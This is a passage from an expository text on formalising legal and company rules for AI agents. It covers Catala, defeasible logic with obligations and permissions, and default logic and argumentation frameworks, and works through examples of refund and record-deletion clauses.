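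Some clauses yield several rules because the programming language can't express them in one. Bench-Capon and Coenen give the example of a clause that grants someone the status P if, and only if, the person is "Q or R and S". Prolog needs one rule for Q and another for R and S, and it leaves the "only if" implicit in the assumption that whatever the program can't prove is false. The encoder also has to decide how to group the "or" and the "and". Bench-Capon and Coenen used an intermediate version, formal but close to the original sentence, which a program then compiled into executable rules. Experts could check the intermediate version without reading the compiled one.

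Duties that the text only implies are harder to trace. Britain's Mines and Quarries Act 1954 required buildings on the surface of a mine to be "kept in safe condition", but that section didn't name anyone responsible. Bench-Capon and Coenen added the mine manager to their encoding as the person responsible. Their rule for that section also checks whether the building is a workplace, which only the next section mentions, so even an encoding meant to demonstrate isomorphism combined two sections in one rule. Clause r4 also implies a duty, since an agent can't obey it without checking for a flag before each refund. If the encoder adds a rule for this duty, its address should mark it as an inference from r4, so that readers don't look for its wording in the Fraud Procedure.

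### Catala

Catala is the most developed attempt to build these ideas into a programming language. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) designed it with lawyers for rules that compute something, such as taxes and benefits. They had found that lawyers in French agencies write a specification in ordinary language and programmers then code from it, often without looking at the statute. *Catala* (2022), a French-language article about the project, reproduces an expression from the state's income-tax program and notes that only the person who wrote the expression could know which article of law it represents.

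A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each paragraph followed by its code. Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate this on Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from selling one's main home. The seller must have owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. One paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, and a later one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Leaving out the code that connects the spouses, the two paragraphs become:

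definition gain_cap equals $250,000
exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000

The second line appears under the second paragraph, where Congress put the exception, and the first line is unchanged. Before writing any of this, the encoders had to list what the section leaves implicit, including periods of ownership and types of tax return. They also had to establish that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap.

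The core of the language is a restricted form of prioritized default logic, in which general rules hold unless a higher-priority exception applies. The compiler gathers all the definitions of a value into a term ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | a :- c⟩, where the e's are exceptions, a is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception gives a value, that is the answer.
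- If two or more do, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none does and a is true, the answer is c.
- If none does and a is false, the term has no value.

An exception can have exceptions of its own, so the definitions form a tree, which the encoder fixes before the program runs. Merigoux and colleagues first let the program compare priorities while running, but dropped this feature because it made the language almost impossible to explain and no statute they examined needed it.

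Drafters of statutes usually mark their exceptions, but r4 doesn't mention r3. If an encoder entered both as plain definitions of whether a refund is allowed, the program would stop at the first refund on a flagged account. Stopping is inconvenient for the customer, but it is better for an audit than an answer based on a priority that nobody chose.

Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a proof checker, to verify the most delicate step of the compilation, which turns these terms into ordinary program code. The proof took 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work, during which they discovered that the theorem they first set out to prove was false. The working compiler uses a separate version of that step, about 100 lines long, which the team compared with the verified one by eye. The proof also doesn't show whether the encoder understood the statute.

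They tested the language on about 15% of Section 121, which took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, and on the entire French family benefits computation, which draws on 27 articles of law. On their test cases, the benefits program agreed with the state's online simulator. They then read the simulator's source code, part of a project called OpenFisca, and found an error that the tests had missed. The code ignored an exemption from the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca corrected the mistake.

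Their evidence that lawyers can do such reading is weaker. They showed 18 law students who had never programmed the code for part of Section 121, in which they had deliberately reversed a "less than or equal" sign. After a question session, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and only two of those seven spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but it is more of a warning for a company that wants its privacy team to sign off on rules. Guintchev (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, lists incomprehensibility to non-experts among the drawbacks of writing law in a formal language. Putting the text beside the code shows readers where to look, but they still have to understand the code.

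Tools can do some of the checking. *CUTECat* (2024) runs Catala programs on partly symbolic inputs to explore their different branches. The release notes for Catala's *Version 1.1.0* describe a graphical editor for test cases and a warning when two conflicting definitions have identical conditions.

Official use of Catala still seems to be at the trial stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the French family benefits fund and one with the tax authority. The project's description in OCaml's *package catala* calls it a research project with an unstable compiler. Catala has probably not replaced the older language M for computing income tax, since code.gouv.fr's *Mlang*, an entry in the French government's software catalogue, describes M as the language used for that purpose.

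*Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies Catala beyond taxes and benefits, to a rule of Dutch insolvency law. The rules are handwritten, and a language model supplies only the inputs, such as whether the facts of a case meet a condition. The same division would suit the refund agent because the model could not rewrite r4, though it could still misjudge a fact. Clauses r1 and r5 concern duties and deadlines, so they would need more than Catala offers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending Catala with deontic and temporal operators.

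### Testing the rules on cases

Cristani and colleagues make testing part of the encoding. A coder first turns the legal text into rules of four types: strict rules for definitions, defeasible rules for ordinary facts about the world, defeasible rules with deontic operators, and priorities. The coder then encodes some realistic scenarios in the same way, compares the program's decision on each with their own, and marks any disagreement for review.

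Their main example is the Italian law on homicide, which punishes whoever causes a death with at least 21 years in prison, or life if the killer used poison or planned the killing. One participant encoded the basic offence as:

⇒ O ¬death ⊗ basic_punishment
basic_punishment ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years

The sign ⊗ means that if someone breaches the duty on its left, the one on its right becomes due. The article states only a penalty, so the encoder had to supply the duty not to kill, another implied duty. The encoding also changes a minimum of 21 years to exactly 21 years. A reviewer comparing it with the article would probably notice, but a scenario would reveal the error only if the expected sentence were longer than 21 years.

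In the scenario, Mario poisons his brother Alberto with arsenic after years of mistreatment. The program derives life imprisonment from the encoded facts, partly because a rule written for this case treats buying and using the arsenic as premeditation. One participant disagreed, arguing that the mistreatment counted as provocation and might offset the use of poison, though probably not the premeditation. A test like this can reveal a disagreement about the law, but the coders still need someone with authority to decide which answer the program should give.

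Cristani and colleagues treat the mapping from each fragment of text to its rules as the explanation of the encoding. They don't describe a separate log of the reasons behind each choice. With r4, the mapping would show that "may not" became F, but not that the encoder had considered and rejected a weaker reading, or whom the encoder asked about the date of the flag. The company would have to keep those notes itself, next to the source address.

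## Deriving conclusions with defeasible logic

Once r3 and r4 are encoded, defeasible logic gives a procedure for working out whether a customer with a flagged account can get a refund. Donald Nute developed the logic in the 1980s, and in 1993 David Billington showed that no statement is both provable and unprovable in it. Billington then worked with Grigoris Antoniou, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher on the version described here, which is the basis for later programs. In *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, Maher describes the logic as a generalization of networks of categories, in which facts about penguins automatically override facts about birds. Defeasible logic replaces this built-in preference with priorities that the encoder writes down.

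### The parts of a theory

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, define a defeasible theory as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R a set of rules and > the superiority relation. There are three kinds of rule, which makes five ingredients:

- Facts are statements that the program takes as beyond dispute, such as "this is a purchase".
- Strict rules (→) include definitions, such as case_open → flagged_account.
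- Defeasible rules (⇒) include r3 and r4.
- Defeaters (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establish one. For example, register_offline ⇝ ¬delete would stop the agent from concluding that it must delete a record while the register of legal holds is down, without establishing that it must keep the record.
- The superiority relation lists the priorities, such as r4 > r3. It must not run in a circle.

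The priorities are inputs to the logic, which uses them only between rules with exactly opposite conclusions. If one encoder writes "refund" and another writes "return_payment" for the same act, the program finds no conflict, so a priority between the two rules has no effect.

The program treats a strict rule like a defeasible one when the rule's premise is only presumed. For example, if the company only presumes that a case is open, a contrary rule can block case_open → flagged_account. In Nute's 1994 version, strict rules instead ranked above defeasible ones.

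### Proof conditions

A conclusion is a literal, meaning an atom or its negation, with one of four tags. +Δq means q follows from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂q means q follows defeasibly. −Δq and −∂q mean there is a proof that q does not follow in the corresponding way. A derivation is a list of such conclusions, each based on earlier ones.

Let ~q be the opposite of q, and A(r) the conditions of rule r. R[q] is the set of all rules for q, Rₛ[q] contains only the strict ones, and R_sd[q] contains the strict and defeasible ones but no defeaters. The conditions for definite conclusions are:

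- **+Δq**: q ∈ F, or ∃r ∈ Rₛ[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +Δa
- **−Δq**: q ∉ F, and ∀r ∈ Rₛ[q] ∃a ∈ A(r): −Δa

q definitely follows if it is a fact, or if every condition of some strict rule for it definitely follows. Proving that q does not definitely follow requires showing that q is not a fact and that every strict rule for it has a condition that does not definitely follow.

For a defeasible conclusion **+∂q**, the program needs either +Δq or all three of these:

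1. ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a
2. −Δ~q
3. ∀s ∈ R[~q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] such that t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a

The program first finds an applicable rule for q, one whose conditions all hold. It then checks that the opposite of q doesn't definitely follow. Finally, it lists every rule for the opposite, including defeaters, and shows that each is inapplicable or that an applicable rule for q beats it.

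For **−∂q**, the program needs −Δq and any one of these:

1. ∀r ∈ R_sd[q] ∃a ∈ A(r): −∂a
2. +Δ~q
3. ∃s ∈ R[~q] such that ∀a ∈ A(s): +∂a, and ∀t ∈ R_sd[q]: either ∃a ∈ A(t): −∂a, or t ≯ s

The conclusion q cannot be derived if no rule for it applies, if its opposite definitely follows, or if some applicable rule for the opposite is undefeated.

### The flagged refund, line by line

Deontic operators complicate the conditions slightly, so the first derivation uses a plain atom, "allowed", for the refund's being allowed:

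definition: case_open → flagged_account
r3: purchase ⇒ allowed
r4: purchase, flagged_account ⇒ ¬allowed

The facts are that there is a purchase and that the fraud team has an open case. Without a priority, the program derives:

1. +Δ purchase (fact)
2. +Δ case_open (fact)
3. +Δ flagged_account (from 2, by the definition)
4. +∂ purchase (from 1)
5. +∂ flagged_account (from 3)
6. −Δ allowed (not a fact, and no strict rule for it)
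7. −Δ ¬allowed (likewise)
8. −∂ allowed (from 6; r4 applies by 4 and 5, and r3 does not beat it)
9. −∂ ¬allowed (from 7; r3 applies by 4, and r4 does not beat it)

The program concludes neither that the refund is allowed nor that it isn't. Other versions of the logic differ in how such an unresolved conflict affects conclusions that depend on it.

Now suppose the company adds r4 > r3. Lines 1 to 8 stay the same, but line 9 becomes:

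9. +∂ ¬allowed (r4 applies by 4 and 5; line 6 rules out a definite "allowed"; the only opposing rule is r3, and r4 > r3)

Line 8 appears in both derivations, so an agent that checks only whether it can prove "allowed" would refuse the refund in both cases. In the first case, it would refuse because the company never decided which clause prevails. An agent's log should therefore record the result for both "allowed" and "¬allowed".

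### Team defeat

In condition 3 for +∂q, the rule t that beats an opposing rule need not be the rule r that supports q, and different rules can beat different opponents. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this feature, called team defeat, with the platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to call it a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. Suppose the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule. Neither rule beats both opponents, but it still follows that the platypus is a mammal because each opponent is beaten by one of them.

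This seems right for the platypus, but it can surprise a company. Suppose the company had ranked r3 above r4 and also decided that a clause refunding faulty goods prevails over a ban on refunding gift cards. A customer with a flagged account who returns a faulty gift card would then get a refund. Both priorities may be sensible, but nobody has approved refunding a suspected fraudster for a gift card.

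### Proving that something does not follow

The negative tags are necessary because the program can set aside an opposing rule only after proving that one of its conditions fails. If there is no open fraud case, the program proves −∂ case_open and then −∂ flagged_account. Rule r4 is then inapplicable, so +∂ allowed follows from r3 without a priority between the two rules.

Like negation as failure in the British Nationality Act program, this works only if the facts are complete. An agent that fails to load the list of fraud cases will conclude that no account is flagged, even if some are. Defeaters can help, as in the example of the offline register, but only if the encoder anticipated the failure and the agent can detect it.

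The logic also leaves some questions open. Suppose one clause flags every account whose refunds are suspended, and another suspends refunds on every flagged account. If nothing else supports either condition for an account, a person can see that the account isn't flagged. The program can't prove this, because it would have to refute each condition before it could refute the other. It therefore can't apply r4 or set it aside, and without a priority it derives neither +∂ allowed nor −∂ allowed. Antoniou and colleagues give the smallest case, a theory whose only rule is p → p.

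### Adding obligations and permissions

The atom "allowed" worked for one refund, but a policy also needs to distinguish what the agent does from what it may or must do. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, attach the deontic operator to the rule's arrow. A prohibition becomes an obligation to refrain:

r3: purchase ⇒P refund
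r4: purchase, flagged_account ⇒O ¬refund

If the agent refunds the purchase anyway, the fact "refund" and the obligation O¬refund can both hold, and the program reports a violation instead of a contradiction.

The proof conditions have the same structure as before. Deriving an obligation requires an applicable obligation rule, and every obligation or permission rule for the opposite must be inapplicable or beaten. Deriving a permission requires an applicable permission rule, but only obligation rules for the opposite can block it, because being permitted to do something is compatible with being permitted not to. Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never derives both Oq and O¬q, provided that the priorities contain no cycle and the facts contain no conflicting obligations or permissions. Therefore, unlike in standard deontic logic, the conflict between r1 and r2 can't make everything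 obligatory.

An exception needs the right operator. For example, a rule may forbid U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the encoder writes the exception as an obligation that prevails over the ban, instead of a permission, drivers who see the sign must make a U-turn.

The distinction between strong and weak permission now has an exact form. An act q is strongly permitted if the program derives +∂P q from a rule that grants permission. It is weakly permitted if the program derives −∂O ~q, meaning that it has proved that no prohibition on q follows. For a purchase on a flagged account, the results are:

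| Priority | Refund forbidden | Refund strongly permitted | Refund weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes |
| r4 > r3 | Yes | No | No |
| r3 > r4 | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the dangerous one because clause r4 explicitly forbids the refund, but r3 blocks r4 and neither prevails, so the refund is weakly permitted. An agent allowed to do anything that isn't forbidden would pay the refund, while one that needs a strong permission would not. Similarly, if a request conflicts with a legal hold and no priority decides between r1 and r2, both deleting and keeping the record are weakly permitted.

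A designer can also make the agent stop in this situation. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm rules about pushing a cube across a grid. When a sign turns red, one rule requires the cube to be in the center cell and another forbids it, with no priority between them. Both options then count as weakly permitted, and a further rule forbids the arm to move whenever that happens. This requires a logic in which weak permissions can trigger other rules. In the 2012 system, only strong permissions can do so by default, though Governatori and colleagues describe extending this to weak permissions as trivial.

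Versions of the logic can also give different results for the same case. Suppose a new clause permits the agent to delete a record under hold if the company's lawyers approve, and this clause prevails over r2. In the 2012 system, the permission removes r2 as an obstacle, and r1 again obliges the agent to delete. In the version in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025), only obligation rules can defend an obligation, so the duty under r1 does not return. The company could have meant either result, so its records should state which version the agent runs.

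### How long the reasoning takes

An agent that checks its policies before every action needs quick answers. Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in O(N) time, where N is the number of symbols in the theory. By contrast, the corresponding problem in default logic is co-NP-hard even for very simple rules, and known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Governatori and colleagues also proved a linear bound for their system with obligations and permissions.

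Maher's algorithm first rewrites the theory into an equivalent one without priorities or defeaters, then works forward from the facts. Whenever it proves a literal, it deletes that literal from the conditions of other rules, and whenever it refutes one, it deletes the rules that depend on it. A rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion. The algorithm deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the theory. Team defeat adds no further work, but the rewriting adds a lot. Removing the priorities alone can turn one rule into four and adds two more rules for each priority, and Maher reports a large constant overhead. The encoder and the auditor can still work with the original rules.

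The result assumes that the rules contain no variables. A clause about "any customer" is shorthand for one rule per customer, and a clause relating two accounts would have a trillion instances in a company with a million accounts. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020), which studies a related logic, finds that inference is linear for propositional theories but exponential for arbitrary ones. In practice, a refund agent can avoid this growth by loading only the facts about the customer it is serving.

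Checking a whole process in advance is also harder than checking one action. Governatori, in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, notes that deciding whether a business process has at least one compliant course is NP-complete, and deciding whether every course complies is coNP-complete. A company can easily check the agent's next refund, but may struggle to prove beforehand that no sequence of the agent's actions could breach the policies. Governatori adds that this limit has not seemed to matter much in pilot projects.

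### Working reasoners

SPINdle is an open-source Java program that other software can embed. In *The making of SPINdle*, Lam and Governatori (2009) report that it handles both plain and deontic theories, including some with over a million rules. In *Houdini (unchained)*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2022) compared it with their newer reasoner, Houdini, on 500 random theories of 1,000 to 10,000 rules. The reasoning itself took a fraction of a second on an ordinary desktop computer. Random theories are a poor substitute for real policies, but few companies are likely to have a larger rulebook for one agent.

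In the programming language Turnip, the encoder must declare every term before using it, and can attach a description in plain English. The refund clauses would look roughly like this:

Atom refund "the agent refunds the purchase"
r3: purchase => [P] refund
r4: purchase & flagged_account => [F] refund
r4 >> r3

The other two atoms would each have a line like the first, and the last line is the priority. Turnip also calculates with dates and durations, which r1 needs for its 30 days.

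Regorous checks business processes, using SPINdle for the reasoning. Staff draw the process as a diagram of tasks and annotate each task with its effects. The program then generates the possible sequences of tasks. After each task in a sequence, it updates the facts, determines which obligations are in force, and marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending. If it finds a breach, it reports the tasks and rules involved. It can also check a log of past events in the same way, which would suit an auditor of an AI agent.

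Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, reports a test on real regulation, the complaint-handling section of Australia's 2012 consumer code for telecommunications. The section has about 100 clauses, and encoding it by hand produced 176 rules, 223 atoms and 7 priorities. Most of its obligations resemble r1, in that a company can meet them by doing something once before a deadline. The telecoms company in the test had no formal descriptions of its processes, so the researchers modelled them with its staff. Regorous found several breaches of the new code, including some that the company's analysts had missed but later accepted as genuine. The largest of the six final models had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and took about 40 seconds to check on a laptop.

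This is good evidence that the method works on regulation of realistic size. It is weaker evidence of how well the method resolves conflicts, because the code was drafted as a single document and needed only seven priorities. Policies from separate teams would probably need more. Governatori, who helped design the method, doesn't report how long the encoding took or how many breaches the program missed.

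The robot arm is a more recent test of whether such reasoning can control an agent as it acts. Waldner and colleagues had the planner predict the result of each possible push and discard those that would put the cube in a forbidden cell. In 400 runs the arm obeyed the rules 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as an arm that ignored them. Many of the breaches happened because the planner wrongly predicted that the cube would stop in a legal cell, when it slid into the forbidden one. Adding a safety margin for such errors raised compliance to 88.7%. A refund agent reads its facts from a database instead of a camera, but those facts can also be wrong, so r4 protects the company only if the fraud flag is correct.

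## Default logic and argumentation frameworks

If no priority decides between r1 and r2, defeasible logic derives neither a duty to delete the record nor a duty to keep it. Default logic and formal argumentation can instead list each coherent way of settling the conflict, called an extension. Here the agent deletes the record in one extension and keeps it in the other. The list is useful to policy owners because an unexpected second extension usually means that a priority is missing. It is less useful to the agent, which can act on only one extension.

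### Reiter's defaults

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for conclusions that people draw from incomplete information and may later have to give up. A default has the form

α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

and means roughly "given α, conclude γ, as long as each β is consistent with everything else one concludes". The α is the prerequisite, the βs are the justifications and γ is the consequent. Clauses like r1 need only one justification, which is the same as the consequent. Let "delete" mean that the agent is to delete the record, and "¬delete" that it is to keep it. Then:

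r1: request : delete / delete
r2: hold : ¬delete / ¬delete

A theory is a pair (F, D) of facts and defaults. The lecture slides *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* define its extensions in stages. A set E is an extension if it is the union of E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where:

E₀ = F
Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ) ∪ {γ | some default α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ in D has α ∈ Eᵢ and no ¬βⱼ ∈ E}

Th(Eᵢ) is everything that follows from Eᵢ in classical logic. The definition looks circular because the last condition refers to the finished set E, so in practice one guesses E, runs the stages and checks whether they reproduce it.

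Suppose a customer has asked for deletion, the record is under hold, and we guess that E contains "delete". Default r1 applies, because its prerequisite is a fact and the guess doesn't contain "¬delete". Default r2 doesn't apply, because its justification contradicts the guess. The stages therefore add "delete" but not "¬delete", which matches the guess. Guessing "¬delete" works the same way. A guess that contains neither fails, because both defaults would then apply and the stages would produce both conclusions. The theory therefore has two extensions. Each is consistent, so the conflict no longer implies that the agent must refund every purchase.

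*Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) describes default logic as credulous and defeasible logics as sceptical. In default logic, a rule can apply in any extension that doesn't already contain the opposite conclusion, whereas in defeasible logic it can apply only once every opposing rule has been defeated.

### Horty's priorities

Reiter's defaults all have the same strength. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, treats defaults as providing reasons, some stronger than others because they are more specific, more reliable or backed by more authority. Rintanen (1998) argues that because priorities among defaults have such varied sources, it makes sense to study them as an abstract ordering.

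Horty's defaults have only a premise and a conclusion, so r1 is request ⇒ delete again. A scenario S is any subset of the defaults, and the task is to find the right subset to act on. Given the facts W and a scenario S, a default is:

- triggered, if W and the conclusions of S imply its premise;
- conflicted, if W and the conclusions of S imply the opposite of its conclusion;
- defeated, if a triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that contradicts its own;
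- binding, if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. With a request and a hold as the facts, there are four scenarios to check:

| Scenario | Binding defaults, no priority | Binding defaults, r2 > r1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | r1 and r2 | r2 |
| r1 only | r1 | None |
| r2 only | r2 | r2 |
| r1 and r2 | None | None |

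A scenario is stable when its table entry matches the rules in the scenario. Without a priority, "r1 only" and "r2 only" are both stable, which gives the same two extensions as before. With r2 > r1, only "r2 only" is stable, so the agent must keep the record. The priority takes effect in the second row, where r2 is conflicted but still triggered, which is enough to defeat r1.

Horty calls the right subset a proper scenario, and requires its conclusions to be grounded in the facts as well as requiring it to be stable. The previous section described a pair of clauses, one flagging every account whose refunds are suspended and the other suspending refunds on every flagged account. A scenario containing both can be stable with no evidence against the customer, because each clause triggers the other. The grounding requirement excludes such scenarios. Default logic then leaves both clauses out,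 r4 isn't triggered, and r3 allows the refund. Basic defeasible logic couldn't settle this case without a priority.

Some default theories have no proper scenario. Suppose one clause flags every new account, and a stronger clause clears any flagged account. If the agent accepts the flag, the stronger clause is triggered and defeats the first, but if the agent doesn't accept it, the stronger clause isn't triggered and nothing prevents flagging. Horty suggests restricting how people write defaults, generalizing the definition, or accepting that some theories have no proper scenario. A company with clauses like these should probably rewrite them.

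### When accounts of priority disagree

Gerhard Brewka's prioritized default logic (PDL) builds an extension by applying the strongest available default at each step. In *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic*, Brewka (1994) also uses it for priorities that are themselves conclusions of the theory. For r1 and r2, PDL gives the same results as Horty's approach. If r2 is stronger, it applies first and blocks r1. Without a priority, either can apply first.

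Accounts of priority can disagree when one rule triggers another. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, analyse a standard puzzle about a Corporal O'Reilly, who has orders from three officers. The Captain wants the heating on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, wants the window shut in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, wants the window open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and three procedures give three answers:

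| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Shut | Colonel's |
| Reduction | On | Open | Major's |
| Optimization | No duty | Shut | Captain's |

Greedy works like PDL. The Colonel's order isn't available at the start, since nothing yet calls for heating, so the Major's order applies first and the Captain's next. The Colonel's order then becomes available, but it can't be applied because the Major's has already settled the question of the window. Reduction starts from a candidate outcome, treats every order whose condition holds in that outcome as unconditional, and runs Greedy on the result. The Colonel's order is now available from the start and takes precedence over the Major's. Optimization considers the orders from highest rank to lowest and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, so it drops the Captain's. Horty's definitions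 give the same answer as Reduction, because the Colonel's order, once triggered, defeats the Major's.

Only Optimization satisfies both senior officers, but it leaves the corporal without heating. If the heating is already on, all three procedures open the window. They differ only on whether a duty not yet carried out can trigger another duty. This is deontic detachment, which caused trouble in Chisholm's paradox. A company would face the same question if a local procedure required the agent to open a case and a group policy governed open cases. A complete ranking of the clauses would not settle it, because the procedures differ even though the officers are completely ranked.

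### Dung's frameworks

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Phan Minh Dung (1995) asks when one can accept an argument that other arguments attack. Dung starts with two governments that do not recognize each other, and each blames the other for blocking negotiations. Then one argues that it is justified in not recognizing the other, because the other is a terrorist government. If nobody answers this argument, the government that made it wins the exchange.

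An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. What the arguments consist of doesn't matter. Dung's definitions build on each other:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks everything that attacks the argument.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if each member is acceptable with respect to it.
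- A preferred extension is an admissible set that one cannot enlarge without losing admissibility.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) contains every argument that is acceptable with respect to S. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes.

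Suppose the fraud team has now answered the encoder's question about r4, by saying that r4 doesn't apply if the flag came after the purchase. A customer asks for both deletion and a refund. The record is under hold, and the fraud team flagged the account a week after the purchase. There are five arguments:

- **A1**: the customer asked for deletion, so the agent must delete the record (r1).
- **A2**: the record is under hold, so the agent must not delete it (r2).
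- **A3**: this is a purchase, so the agent may refund it (r3).
- **A4**: the account is flagged, so the agent may not refund the purchase (r4).
- **A5**: the flag came after the purchase, so r4 does not apply.

A1 and A2 attack each other, as do A3 and A4, and A5 attacks A4. Without priorities, the calculation for the grounded extension is:

F(∅) = {A5}
F({A5}) = {A3, A5}
F({A3, A5}) = {A3, A5}

Nothing attacks A5, so it comes in at once. A5 then defends A3 by attacking A4. A1 and A2 never come in, because each would have to rely on itself for its defence. The other extensions take a side:

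| Semantics | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Grounded | {A3, A5} |
| Preferred | {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A3, A5} |
| Stable | The same two as preferred |

The agent may refund the purchase under all three semantics, but what it should do about the record depends on which one the company chose. If the company adds r2 > r1, A1's attack on A2 no longer counts, and all three semantics give {A2, A3, A5}.

Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred extension. Each framework also has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, but it may have no stable extension. The smallest example without one is a single argument that attacks itself. If the company's policies produced such an argument about parking permits, and no other argument attacked it, the five-argument graph above would lose both its stable extensions, although parking has nothing to do with refunds. Dung uses social and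 economic problems to argue that a knowledge base without a stable extension need not contain a bug, contrary to common opinion. In a set of company clauses, a bug still seems the most likely explanation. Dung also shows that Reiter's logic is a special case of argumentation in which Reiter's extensions correspond to stable ones, so it isn't surprising that some default theories have no extension either.

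Researchers have begun to use such graphs to supervise learning agents. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives each norm a graph of reasons for setting it aside and reasons for reinstating it, and the facts of the situation determine which reasons are present. Alcaraz acknowledges that people often have to write the norms by hand and that finding the reasons for exceptions can be harder still, so the thesis includes an algorithm for extracting these reasons from data.

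### Building arguments with ASPIC+

Dung's framework leaves the encoder to decide what counts as an argument and which arguments attack which. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European project that ran from 2004 to 2007, derives both from rules. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, define an argument as a tree that starts from premises and applies strict or defeasible rules. If the flag rests on an open fraud case, A4 looks like this:

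B1: purchase
B2: case_open
B3: B2 → flagged_account (by the definition)
B4: B1, B3 ⇒ ¬allowed (by r4)

An objector can attack B4 in three ways. Undermining attacks a premise that is open to doubt, for example by showing that the fraud team entered the case under the wrong customer number. Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step, as r3 does by supporting "allowed". Undercutting attacks the defeasible step itself, as A5 does by denying that r4 applies. Nobody can rebut "flagged_account" in B3, because it follows by a strict rule, so an objector has to attack the open case instead. Modgil and Prakken also let the encoder mark some premises as axioms, which cannot be attacked.

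Priorities determine which attacks succeed. A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if the attacked part of the argument is strictly stronger than the attacker. Without a priority between r3 and r4, their arguments defeat each other. If r4 > r3, only the attack on r3's argument succeeds.

Undercutting attacks succeed whatever the priorities. This is convenient for A5, but it means that a memo from a junior team could disable a group policy. Horty's default logic can also represent undercutting, by letting one default exclude another, even a stronger one. The philosopher John Pollock thought a weaker default shouldn't be able to exclude a stronger one. Horty disagrees, but concedes that an army wouldn't want a captain to cancel a major's command, and tentatively suggests writing protection against such exclusion into the stronger default. A company that ranks its policies is more like an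 army in this respect, so its encoder should check who has the authority to issue each undercutting rule.

### The last link or the weakest

Since an argument can use several rules, ASPIC+ needs a way of turning priorities between rules into priorities between arguments. Modgil and Prakken illustrate the two main options with a professor who snores in a university library:

d1: snores ⇒ misbehaves
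d2: misbehaves ⇒ access_denied
d3: professor ⇒ ¬access_denied

The priorities are d2 > d3 > d1, and it is more certain that the person is a professor than that they snore. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument. The argument for denying access ends with d2, which has priority over d3, the last rule in the opposing argument, so the library may turn the professor away. The weakest-link principle compares the weakest elements of each argument, including the premises. The argument for denying access depends on d1, which is weaker than d3, and on the less certain premise, so the professor gets in.

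Modgil and Prakken report that some researchers prefer last link for legal and other normative rules. The real conflict is between d2 and d3, and d1 only defines what counts as misbehaving. But they also give an example of the same form in which weakest link seems better. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but fitness lovers presumably don't. If the inference from birthplace to being Scottish is weak, the conclusion that the person likes whisky should be weak too.

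Either last link or weakest link could suit the refund clauses. Suppose the company has decided on r4 > r3, and the flag comes from a weak rule of thumb, such as that three refunds in a month suggest fraud. Under last link the agent refuses the refund, and under weakest link it pays. If the fraud team adopted the rule of thumb as its definition of a flagged account, the rule is like d1 and last link seems right. If the rule is only a guess about who is cheating, it is closer to the whisky example. The encoder can't tell which from the rule alone and would have to ask the fraud team.

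O'Reilly's orders have the same form as the library rules. Liao and colleagues prove that, when the priorities rank every norm, last link corresponds to Reduction, and weakest link gives the same result as Greedy if it ignores rules shared by the two arguments being compared. To reproduce Optimization, they had to add further defeats against any argument that uses a norm outside the best set the agent can obey.

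### Defeasible logic as argumentation

Defeasible logic can also be described in terms of arguments. Lam, Governatori and Riveret recall in *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic* an earlier proof that Dung's grounded semantics matches one variant of defeasible logic. This variant lacks team defeat and propagates ambiguity, meaning that an unresolved conflict casts doubt on whatever depends on it. The basic logic of the previous section differs on both points.

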